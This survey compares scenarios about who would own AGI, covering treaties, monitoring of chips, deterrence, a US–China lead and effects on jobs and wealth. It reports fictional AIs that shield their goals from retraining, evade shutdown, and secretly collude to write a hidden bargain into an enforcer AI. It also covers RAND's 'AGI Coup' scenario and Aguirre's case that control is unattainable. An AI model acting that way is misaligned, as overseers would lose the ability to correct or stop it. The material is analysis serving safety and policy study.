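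The author thought it plausible that the deal would collapse and lead to war. He chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. He tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. Because he had borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, he wasn't sure whether these problems revealed something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. The scenario makes a good case that AIs with different owners could have reasons to collude, but a much weaker one for this particular settlement.

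### The leading systems can stop newcomers

The owners in Earth 2045 prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence, and in Peace Through Prophecy governments suppress advanced research outside their joint programme. Both scenarios mainly guard against newcomers who build their own system, but a newcomer could also steal one. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, reports that security experts at major AI companies have told him the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their companies already and could take what it wanted. If so, even the leading developers cannot reliably keep their models from being stolen.

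Once Agent-4's weights are public in the January 2026 scenario, the US has to persuade each government not to run it. The American offer of computing power and access to Elara-3 is generous, but countries that accept will depend on the US, which hasn't promised them access to future models. Some reasonably prefer an AI they can run on their own computers. They are terribly mistaken about who will be in charge of it, but they would want independence even if Agent-4 were harmless.

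A newcomer with a copied model may soon fall behind, so the leading owners may be able to stop newcomers from overtaking them. Countries that adopt Agent-4 know that America's much greater computing power will eventually leave them far behind, and Elara-3 narrowly regains the lead by December. But in Earth 2045, the owners have to prevent rival superintelligences from existing at all. Even a weaker system can do enough damage, or threaten enough, to force the strongest power to negotiate.

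Three owners able to stop every newcomer would also be very hard to remove. Forethought recommends nearly the opposite arrangement, with data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and access to the most advanced AI kept open to many parties, both within and between countries. This would make it harder for anyone to seize permanent power, but would leave more places from which a dangerous newcomer could emerge. Earth 2045 accepts the risk of permanent power to reduce the risk from newcomers, and does not explain what citizens could do if the three owners abused their position.

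### Owners can check their agreements

The three powers in Earth 2045 interact under "verifiable agreements", and Wood's world relies on independent narrow AIs to monitor weapons. Without such checks, each owner would have to assume that the others were cheating. Checking is difficult because a large computer doing permitted work can look much like one training a forbidden AI. Inspectors cannot tell what the machines in a building are doing just by counting them.

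The January 2026 scenario deals with this by starting with crude checks. Governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, which makes it impossible to train AI on them. People can verify both by visiting the data centres. The cost is enormous, and some fear the economy will collapse. Engineers later fit servers with tamper-resistant devices that show whether anyone is using them for training, so the data centres can restore their connections. According to the scenario, these measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

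Even the crude method could miss some undeclared computing power. Intelligence agencies hope to have kept this below 5% of the world total. Since only about 10% is still legally running, a hidden 5% would be half as large as everything the inspectors can see. Its fast connections would also be intact, so its owner might be the only one still able to train a new model.

If a treaty hands enforcement to an AI, the parties have to check the enforcer as well as each other. In the scenario, human leaders can see that data centres are obeying the treaty, but most of them don't know what else Consensus-1 will do. Even its designers, Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3, are only fairly confident that they have built their secret bargain into its goals. Inspecting buildings and chips is therefore a much more solid basis for an agreement than a promise about how an AI will behave, although inspection can verify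 only limited agreements, such as a pause or a ceiling on computing power. *AI 2040* also depends on a treaty, but uses it to delay superintelligence rather than to entrust the world to a new one.

### Aguirre's *Control Inversion*

Aguirre, who helped create the worldbuilding contest, later argued that people could not control a superintelligence at all on the present path. His study, *Control Inversion* (2025), defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. In the January 2026 scenario, OpenBrain has lost most of these abilities by October. It can't read much of Agent-4's reasoning, Agent-4 can protect its goals from further training, and switching off OpenBrain's copies leaves the others running.

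*Control Inversion* gives three reasons to doubt that people can stay in control. First, control is adversarial, and it pits people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that human control of it would be impossible or meaningless. Third, competitive races and economic pressure to delegate undermine whatever safeguards developers design. These pressures are also the main reason to expect that tools will turn into agents.

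The argument about speed can be illustrated with a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of the company. During eight hours of sleep, 400 hours pass for the staff, or ten 40-hour working weeks. A two-day weekend lasts them 100 days. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how well-meaning employees find ways to work around their boss and gradually transfer decisions to themselves because the company can't wait, so the executive loses control without a rebellion. Each copy of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* thinks at close to 50 times human speed, so the analogy fits at least one forecast of a system that owners might have to manage.

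People control some machines that act much faster than they do. An engineer can't approve every movement of an aircraft's autopilot, but can test it, limit what it may do and build in a way to disconnect it. An owner might likewise control an AGI through rules fixed in advance instead of constant supervision. This works for an autopilot because engineers know roughly what situations it will meet and because it won't try to evade the rules. A superintelligence that governed an economy would meet situations nobody had foreseen, so its owner would have to rely on the system's interpretation of the rules. *Control Inversion* leaves open a technical route in which developers build systems whose properties they can formally prove and expand their capabilities gradually, but this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities.

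*Control Inversion* takes its title from Aguirre's view that a tool gives power to whoever holds it, whereas an increasingly autonomous AI would absorb power from its owner. He had already argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that companies and nations are both wrong to think they would hold the power of a superintelligence. According to the later study, the first developer would control it briefly if at all, and winning the race would only determine who released it. If that is right, the other four premises matter much less, because a clear owner, a loyal alliance or a well-monitored treaty would help people only until they built the superintelligence.

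Clark found the analogy quite persuasive and the wider arguments increasingly hard to rebut, because problems that Aguirre and others had predicted now appear in deployed AI systems. He works at Anthropic, which builds such systems, so he has no obvious commercial reason to agree. But misbehaviour in present models shows only that developers' current methods are unreliable. The stronger claim, that control of a superintelligence is practically unattainable, rests on the arguments about speed and conflict.

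*Control Inversion* treats control of a superintelligence as nearly hopeless, and predicts a much faster step from AGI to superintelligence than people commonly assume. If it is right, the five safe years of AGI that the contest required need a special explanation. In Peace Through Prophecy, the explanation is that governments limit the systems in use to slightly above human ability. Earth 2045 is much harder to reconcile with the study because it has three superintelligences that obey their owners.

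The study and the contest are compatible in principle, since a person can ask for descriptions of a good outcome while thinking it unlikely. But Aguirre now opposes building the AGI that every contest entrant had to assume. In the subtitle of *Keep the Future Human*, he calls for closing "the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute has also publicised a call to prohibit superintelligence, in which prominent figures ask for controllable tools for health, energy and education instead.

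Aguirre's preference for tools connects this later work to Earth 2045, the 2019 scenario that tried to combine tools with superintelligence. His later position leaves out superintelligence. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, insists that AI must remain "a human tool" and proposes many kinds of AI short of uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence. Axios reports that researchers at the AI Futures Project think people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it. If they are right, someone will eventually have to solve the problem of control that Aguirre wants to avoid.

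## Rivalry, deterrence and agreement between the owners

In Earth 2045, a treaty prevents war between rival AGI owners, and the worldbuilding contest ruled it out with a ground rule. Other writers have had to work out what might keep the peace, and they disagree especially about whether a large lead for one side would prevent a war or provoke one.

### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) built eight scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They combined two paths of AGI development, one led by a single actor and one in which several race closely, with four outcomes: a stronger US, stronger US adversaries, both sides weakened, or a halt to AGI development. They drafted the scenarios from published work, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They chose outcomes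 with large effects, including improbable ones, and said that none was a prediction.

| Scenario | What happens to AGI | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Developers in the US, Europe, China and Japan all build it | The US and its allies |
| Cold War 2 | The US and China build roughly equal systems | China, relative to the US |
| The Wild Frontier | It becomes cheap and spreads everywhere | Non-state actors, at the expense of states |
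| The Corked Bottle | A treaty restricts it after an accident | Nobody clearly |
| The New '90s | American companies build it under government control | The US |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China puts it to use faster and more smoothly | China |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies rush it into use | The AGIs |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | A growing American lead alarms China | Nobody, as the rivals move towards war |

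Pavel and colleagues measured gains against each country's position before AGI. They therefore count Cold War 2 as a success for America's adversaries, because the US has lost its clear economic and military edge, even though neither side is ahead. In this scenario, the two powers hardly cooperate on safety. Each tries to deny the other chips and research, and to make other countries dependent on its own AGI.

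These scenarios differ in their assumptions about security, rivals' progress and the cost of AGI. If AGI helps attackers and defenders equally, the US can let it spread among allies, as in the coalition scenario. In The New '90s, AI finds security flaws much more easily than it fixes them, so the US government takes direct control. Foreign rivals in that scenario are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. Cold War 2 has only two main owners because AGI stays expensive, whereas in The Wild Frontier it is cheap enough for companies, criminals and political radicals to own.

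The Corked Bottle begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. The leading states sign a treaty that restricts AGI and opens their data centres to international monitors. The monitoring is patchy, and the US and China both keep funding AGI in breach of the treaty, though progress is much slower. Pavel and colleagues classify this scenario as a halt, but a slow race continues under the treaty.

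A treaty between rival AGI owners can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose a power gets 3 points if both comply, 1 if both cheat, 5 if it cheats alone and 0 if it alone complies. Suppose also that monitors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and the other side then abandons the treaty too. Cheating brings an average of 5(1 − q) + q points, or 5 − 4q. This is less than 3 only if *q* is more than one half, so monitors who miss most violations can't deter cheating.

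The danger of AGI can make cooperation easier. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. In the example above, suppose an open race is worth −10 points to each side because it might destroy both. Monitors then need to catch only about 13% of violations. But this works only if a side considering cheating believes the other would respond by racing, even though racing would now badly hurt the other side too.

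In The AGI Coup, companies and armed forces hand more and more work to AGIs because cautious competitors fall behind. The AGIs coordinate with one another and become so essential that people can't switch them off, even after noticing their misbehavior. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that this requires collusion on a greater scale than researchers have yet demonstrated.

Mushroom Cloud Computing deals most directly with rivalry. In it, China's leaders fear that America's lead in AI and its restrictions on chips will leave them permanently behind, and they consider drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan in 1941, whose government chose war over decline under American sanctions. They add that China's nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy may restrain it. China's beliefs about AGI could matter more than AGI's actual capabilities.

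None of the eight scenarios by Pavel and colleagues resembles Earth 2045. The closest is Cold War 2, in which the owners have no treaty. They also considered an outcome in which the US and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else, but did not give it a separate scenario because such gains usually favour one side.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

In a tabletop exercise, the players choose whether to attack or sign an agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons about AI races from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which took almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, but a few at conferences had up to 60.

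Two of the four teams represent states and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among different AI technologies, without knowing the others' choices. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the results, partly from scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Each team has its own victory conditions, but in some outcomes everybody loses.

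The companies usually ended up in a race. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it in private. American companies tended to side with the US and Chinese companies with China, so four competitors became two blocs. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI, much as China might in Mushroom Cloud Computing. Players also fought over Taiwan and disrupted the supply of chips, which slowed AI development but did not stop it. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events.

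Good endings in the games almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Companies seldom cooperated unless a government made them, and players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. Over the four years, the facilitators became more worried about war. They also came to think that an agreement should guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments, and they grew more willing to accept a Chinese "win" under such a guarantee.

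These lessons come from three people who helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. Their written records cover only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups included people who knew a lot about AI. No game took place in China, although eight were fully remote. The facilitators found that, in the games, China was usually more consistent than the US in its efforts to reduce risk. That probably reflects how Western players imagine the Chinese government more than how it would behave.

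The AI Futures Project has run about 100 games of its own. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that the American and Chinese players quite often agree to shut down AI worldwide, but usually only after a superintelligent AI has escaped control.

### How *AI 2040: Plan A* would work

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project imagines the two governments agreeing earlier, in 2029, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

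*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the two governments begin with the chips. Only a few companies can design or make AI chips, so the governments can order them to supply only licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres that both sides can monitor, using equipment that engineers could have ready in a year or two.

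Next, the companies publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, and a running record of what happens in their research data centres. This lets competitors and foreign governments spot dangerous work quickly, and competitors have a commercial reason to report it. The companies keep the weights secret so that terrorists can't remove a model's safeguards.

Publication also ends the leaders' advantage in methods, and dozens of companies around the world catch up, so ownership is spread much more widely than in Earth 2045. Each country regulates its own companies, and most major countries eventually join a Consortium that oversees the agreement. The US gives up its lead in algorithms but secures a continuing advantage in computing power.

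In one scenario, the US and China raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step from the early 2030s. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts, and use these AIs to work on alignment. If the work succeeds, around 2040 they give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make policy. An AI could then refuse to launch missiles for a president attempting a coup. Superintelligence comes after this handover. If alignment remains unsolved, they can extend the pause.

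Alexander explains why the planners did not choose a much longer delay. Treaties between rivals often collapse, and he notes that the last American–Russian agreement on nuclear arms expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms will also make dangerous AI cheaper to train in secret. And a government that hid 1.5% of its chips might eventually build superintelligence with them, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than ten years.

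Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant data centres of the leading companies could do so in a few months. He concludes that anyone who thinks cheating would be easy should be even more alarmed by the present race.

### Why Plan A is a recommendation

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A to explain a set of policies and look for their weaknesses, not as a forecast like its earlier *AI 2027*. Its researchers believe most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. They put the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. These figures imply only about a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

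Kokotajlo told Axios that he thinks it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. The scenario's assumptions also favor its plan. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the US makes only good decisions in the scenario, while every other country pursues its interests as usual. This tests whether China would accept a deal offered by a wise American president, but Kokotajlo suspects that the US, as the country in the lead, is less likely to want one.

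### Computing power as a hostage

The delay creates a new danger, because factories keep making chips while AI capability is capped. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of developers who are a year away from superintelligence in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, they might have enough chips to get there in a month. Plan A therefore lets each power destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal, and calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

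Kokotajlo would give the US and China two ways to disable each other's chips without firing missiles at each other's home territory. Engineers could design American chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a code from China, and Chinese chips to depend on a code from the US. The US could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China could build its own in Canada. In a crisis, each power could seize the other's data centres, whose staff would presumably wreck the chips first.

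Some strategists think that rivals can already deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to giving one state dominance. Plan A would make this threat explicit and much less deadly. The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that states would believe it, because a country that destroyed a cheat's data centres would lose its own in return. That loss would become enormous as economies came to depend on AI, so the cheat might bet that nobody would act.

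Kokotajlo wants any government that destroys data centres to suffer heavily for it, so that none does so over a tariff. He accepts that a country might go ahead with superintelligence, betting that the others would not carry out their threat, if its approach looked probably but not certainly safe. He thinks this would still be better than the present race, because outsiders would have had several years to examine the work.

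Davidson would rather stop the growth in computing power and let software improve, because companies would still need time to build data centres if the deal failed. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new kinds of AI to disrupt alignment more than extra copies of a familiar kind would, and spare computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient designs.

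Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres could invite a pre-emptive attack or hasty destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. The comparison is only partly fair to Plan A, because a power that had lost its data centres could still retaliate by withholding its codes. False alarms are a more serious problem, as is seizure if the attackers capture working chips.

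Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their views. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that many would welcome the money and influence.

### Objections to the agreement itself

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining in detail how countries would watch and threaten each other, but not how they would settle a dispute. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AIs that learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban that also binds the US. The essay suggests that a treaty should provide a better way to settle disputes, like the World Trade Organization's procedure, before asking two rivals to put their economies at each other's mercy.

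One of the planners answered that even transparency and case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. This answer defends the arrangement once it exists, but doesn't explain why a cautious government would enter it. A government might also fear that a rival would attack for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres.

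The essay adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear signal to rely on, because radar can detect missiles in flight. Detecting dangerous AI research would depend on the judgement of experts, who often disagree. Total transparency would give them more evidence but would not make them agree. Kokotajlo himself worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

China may also see no need for a deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and lists many industries where China is ahead, including batteries, electric cars and robots. The planner conceded that a confident China would have less reason to sign, but thought this would give the US more reason to. The country that is falling behind generally wants an agreement most, so the best time to reach one may be when both countries think they are losing.

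The plan also raises a privacy problem, because nearly all AI would run on computers that governments could physically monitor. According to the essay, at most 100,000 chips of a standard type would come with a full guarantee that nobody keeps records of customers' conversations, while the plan would allow up to 100 billion such chips with no guarantee. The planner replied that every alternative except a complete shutdown would be worse for privacy, and that the plan could work with a much larger private share.

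A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned whether private companies would still own the AIs under Plan A. The reader argued that a government would be very unlikely to leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed the technology was near and dangerous enough to justify a treaty with China. If the reader is right, Plan A could end up closer to Earth 2045, with a few states as owners.

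Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that developing AGI faster, rather than delaying it, could make relations between the great powers more stable.

### Anthropic's case for a large American lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two months before Plan A, recommends that the US stay well ahead of China. Anthropic develops the Claude models and is one of the competitors. The paper presents two futures for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to be transforming the economy, and argues that American policy will determine which one happens.

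In the first future, the US has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models through distillation (training one model on another's answers). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When an American company reaches a major new capability in 2028, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030. In the second future, the US has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than its rivals, hacks foreign infrastructure more effectively, and sells cheap AI services across much of the world. Neither future includes an AI that escapes control.

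Anthropic fears that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to replace the people they have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression. It also argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic supports safety talks with China and thinks a large lead would give the US more influence in them.

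The argument holds only if the leader uses some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies breathing room to set rules, but it does not propose that American companies slow down. The AI Futures Project does not expect the lead to be large or the winner to be willing to slow down alone. Its researchers guess that the heads of the leading companies, including Anthropic's, understand the danger and carry on, perhaps because each considers himself the lesser evil.

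The sources disagree more sharply about whether a large lead would prevent war. Anthropic believes that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, such an advantage drives China towards war, and losing blocs in Intelligence Rising often turned to force. If AI capability doubled every three months, a 12-month lead would make American models 16 times as capable as Chinese ones, and a 24-month lead would make them 256 times as capable. China might be unable to win a war by then, so it would have a strong reason to act before the gap grew that wide.

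Anthropic and Kokotajlo agree that Chinese companies depend heavily on American work. Anthropic wants to cut China off from American chips and models, whereas Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that slowing American progress would be the most effective way to slow China's. He also thinks export controls have probably made a deal harder, because smuggled chips are difficult to count. If even the Chinese government doesn't know where they are, it can't prove it is complying with the deal. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

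Anthropic's recommendations would also help its business. They would deprive its Chinese competitors of chips, punish companies that copy its models, and promote American AI abroad. That doesn't make its evidence wrong. For example, it cites an analysis that found the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and others can check that figure. But Anthropic presents just two futures, one with a commanding American lead and one with a dangerous Chinese challenge, and leaves out a negotiated slowdown, which would hurt its business most.

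### Whether stories of a race help to cause one

Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned how far China was really racing towards AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the idea in an essay against AI safety regulation.

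The belief that a rival is racing to build AGI can be self-fulfilling. If American officials believe that China is racing, they have a reason to speed up, which gives Chinese officials a reason to follow. RAND's game about Chinese and American AGI programmes offers some support for this. Predd and colleagues found that players who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. All the players faced the same events, but those who already favoured aggressive policies may have found the idea of a first-mover advantage more convincing.

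Scenarios about rival AGIs can reach the people who make decisions about that rivalry. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Its race ending is a warning, but a reader could also conclude from the story that China is two months behind and must not catch up.

The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whether or not anyone writes about it. Anthropic cites statements from the American and Chinese governments and the tens of billions of dollars that China has invested in AI and chips. Some of China's largest chip programmes began years before the American export controls. China's spending is good evidence of competition over AI, but much weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. Anthropic also warns that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and a final winner, although it uses the word elsewhere in the same paper.

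Plan A was open to the same criticism, although it is meant to end the race. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan had conceded too much by assuming that the US would regulate AI only if China did, when many Americans want strict rules regardless. He would now have the US regulate first and approach China if China raced ahead. He expects China to slow down in any case, because its companies would have less American work to copy, so a Chinese slowdown would not necessarily show that the race had been partly an American assumption.

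## Effects on work, wealth and daily life

Ownership of the AGIs affects most people through jobs, incomes, laws and privacy. In most of the scenarios, the economy grows very fast and paid work becomes scarce, but a single AGI could also cause both changes. The number of owners has more effect on who receives the new wealth and what governments can do to their citizens.

### Growth in Earth 2045

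In the 2019 scenario, the Future of Life Institute put world economic growth at about 10% a year on average, and by some measures at up to 20% in the early 2040s. By 2045, world output is ten times its 2019 level, yet inequality is substantially lower. A tenfold rise over 26 years requires growth of about 9.3% a year, which is consistent with the 10% average if both figures are rounded. If growth reached 20% in four of those years, a tenfold rise would require an average of about 7.4% in the other 22.

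The growth comes from AI services, especially in the information sector. Most vehicles drive themselves, and medicine is highly personalised. None of these changes depends on there being three rival systems. Rivalry could raise growth by encouraging investment, or lower it by making each bloc duplicate the others' work, and the scenario gives no reason to expect one effect over the other.

### The Windfall Clause and the Windfall Trust

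The institute credits the fall in inequality partly to the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise to give away money if their annual profits pass a very high level. Companies are much more willing to make this promise before they have the money, because it costs them little while such profits are unlikely.

Nick Bostrom had suggested a similar commitment in *Superintelligence*. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published the full proposal in 2020, a year after Earth 2045 used the name. Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that it has mostly gone unused since. In Earth 2045, all the major American and British AI groups have signed by 2025, and a company's profits first trigger the clause in 2033.

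The money goes to a Windfall Trust, in which every person on Earth holds one share and from which everyone receives a basic income. The timeline puts the Trust at 5% of world GDP in 2039 and 20% in 2044. If 20% is the amount it pays out each year, each person's income from it is easy to estimate:

- World output in 2019 was about $88 trillion, so a tenfold rise makes it $880 trillion in 2019 prices.
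- One-fifth of that is $176 trillion.
- The world's population in 2045 will be about 9.5 billion, according to United Nations projections.
- $176 trillion divided by 9.5 billion is roughly $18,500 per person.

This is well above the 2019 average output per person of about $11,400. But the 20% may instead be the size of the Trust's fund. A fund worth $18,500 per person that paid out 4% a year would give each person only $740. Payments under the first reading would end extreme poverty everywhere, while those under the second would be a useful supplement to other income.

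Even on the more generous reading, in which companies give away half of everything they earn, their profits would have to equal 40% of world output to fund the Trust. The Trust could then make incomes much more equal, but only if a handful of companies first took in a huge share of the world's income and then kept their promise.

Competition between several AGIs could make such profits less likely. If American, European and Chinese systems compete for the same customers, prices should fall, and people would gain through cheaper services rather than through the Trust. Profits would stay high if each bloc kept the others' services out. Even then, an American company that gave away its profits might fear a Chinese rival that reinvested its own, since the timeline lists no Chinese signatories. The clause therefore suits a world with one dominant company better than one with close rivals.

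Anna Yelizarova, who organised the 2022 worldbuilding contest and is one of the Windfall Trust's founding researchers, argues in *The Missing Institution* for a global dividend to share concentrated AI wealth. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess windfall clauses alongside sovereign wealth funds and taxes on robots and computing power. A tax doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but a government can tax only the companies within its reach. If a few countries own all the AGIs, people elsewhere will depend on those countries' generosity.

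### What happens to paid work

Job losses have caused "massive social issues" in Earth 2045, but the institute gave no unemployment figure. In Wood's contest entry, the share of working-age Americans who neither work nor look for work rises from 38% in 2024 to 58% in 2033 and 96% in 2040. By the late 2030s, most people live on a "universal citizens' dividend" paid from automated production, and many spend their time on art, mathematics, sport or shared online worlds.

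Economic theory predicts a change in this direction, whoever owns the AI. In the models reviewed in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), automation typically raises growth and lowers labour's share of income. The economist Restrepo finds that in an economy with AGI, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a computer can do an hour of legal work for $2, employers have little reason to pay a person more. Total output keeps growing with computing power, so labour's share of it falls towards zero.

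Competition between AGI owners could make wages fall faster by making computing cheaper, though it isn't the cause of the fall. A treaty that limited the supply of chips would slow the fall by raising the cost of replacing a person.

Forecasts for less capable AI show the same shift on a smaller scale. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports on Anthropic's scenarios for the US in 2030. In the most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% larger, unemployment is nearly 12%, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group would then earn 59% of the original GDP (0.45 × 1.32), slightly less than before, while investors and other owners would receive the whole gain.

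Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a large study in which economists and AI experts predicted what the economy would look like in 2050 if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030. They predicted that it would grow 3.5% a year, 55% of adults would be working or looking for work, and the richest tenth would hold 80% of wealth. Wood puts the share of adults working or looking for work at only 4% in 2040. He assumed that an AGI could do every part of every job, including those that need creativity and compassion, and that the public would be willing to give up employment within a decade.

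### Inequality that rises and then falls

In Wood's scenario, inequality rises in the 2020s because customers can instantly find the best product, so companies with second-best products fail. The best products depend on AI platforms that very few companies own. Automation also lowers salaries, and companies move their profits wherever taxes are lowest.

Wood attributed the reversal in the 2030s to "better politics". Governments stop undercutting one another on tax, and voters support more redistribution as fewer of them have jobs. The contest's organisers asked how much more or less unequal the world had become, but Wood said only which way inequality had changed.

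His explanation depends on votes continuing to count after most voters have lost their economic importance. His timeline includes the political change this requires, with the share of the world's population living in full democracies rising from 6.4% in 2023 to 100% in 2041. If owners of AGI could influence elections or ignore them, inequality might keep rising. Competition between states is also a problem, because one low-tax country can spoil a tax agreement among the rest. This problem predates AGI, but AGI would greatly increase the amount of money at stake.

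Other entrants expected less equality. In Hall of Mirrors, which won a third prize, inequality persists and AI splits society into media bubbles with irreconcilable views, according to the Future of Life Institute. But medicine and therapy improve, and the bubbles help to support the people inside them. Narrow AI, not AGI, causes both the harm and the benefits. To Light has a single AGI and an AI-designed pill that Future of Life Institute staff describe as greatly extending life and eradicating most diseases. The social changes in these two worlds do not depend on rival AGIs.

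### The economy of *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project predicts much faster economic growth in *AI 2040*, even under a treaty that holds AI back. The workforce normally grows slowly, but AIs and robots can help build more chips and robots, which then do more work. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, *AI 2040* has 60 million AI agents by 2033, running continuously at 20 times human speed, which gives them as much thinking time as 1.2 billion people who never slept.

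American output grows by slightly more than 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Seven years at 80% would multiply it by about 61. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output rises roughly 200-fold over the 2030s. The two figures are compatible if output also triples between 2030 and 2032, or if other countries grow even faster than the US.

Growth would be even faster if governments did not limit the production of robots and computing power to a fourfold increase each year. Companies must buy permits, which become expensive. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a price of about $200,000 per robot in 2032, when the US limit is 80 million robots. If companies bought permits for all 80 million in one year, the government would collect about $16 trillion.

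The US government pays most of the permit money to American adults as a dividend of $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040. With about 270 million adults, the first payment would cost roughly $12 trillion, which the permit money could cover. *Introducing Plan A* gives different amounts, $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, perhaps from an earlier draft. All these amounts take into account very steep falls in prices.

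The dividend grows about 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, but output, growing 80% a year, rises only sixfold, so the dividend's share of the economy must nearly quadruple. This requires American output of at least about $46 trillion in 2032, compared with about $30 trillion in 2025. That is feasible if the boom has already started by then, but by 2035 the government would be collecting and paying out almost everything the economy produced. The comparison is rough because the scenario's figures for output and the dividend may be adjusted for falling prices in different ways.

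In the plan Daniel Kokotajlo describes in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo expects people to feel very rich, with cheap goods and new homes built by robots, and he expects old political factions and ideologies to disappear. He thinks social change will be slowed by people still thinking at their usual speed, though AI advisers will speed it up. He also claims that competition between many AIs will stop any giant company from using its AIs to manipulate elections, because customers can choose between similar, transparent products.

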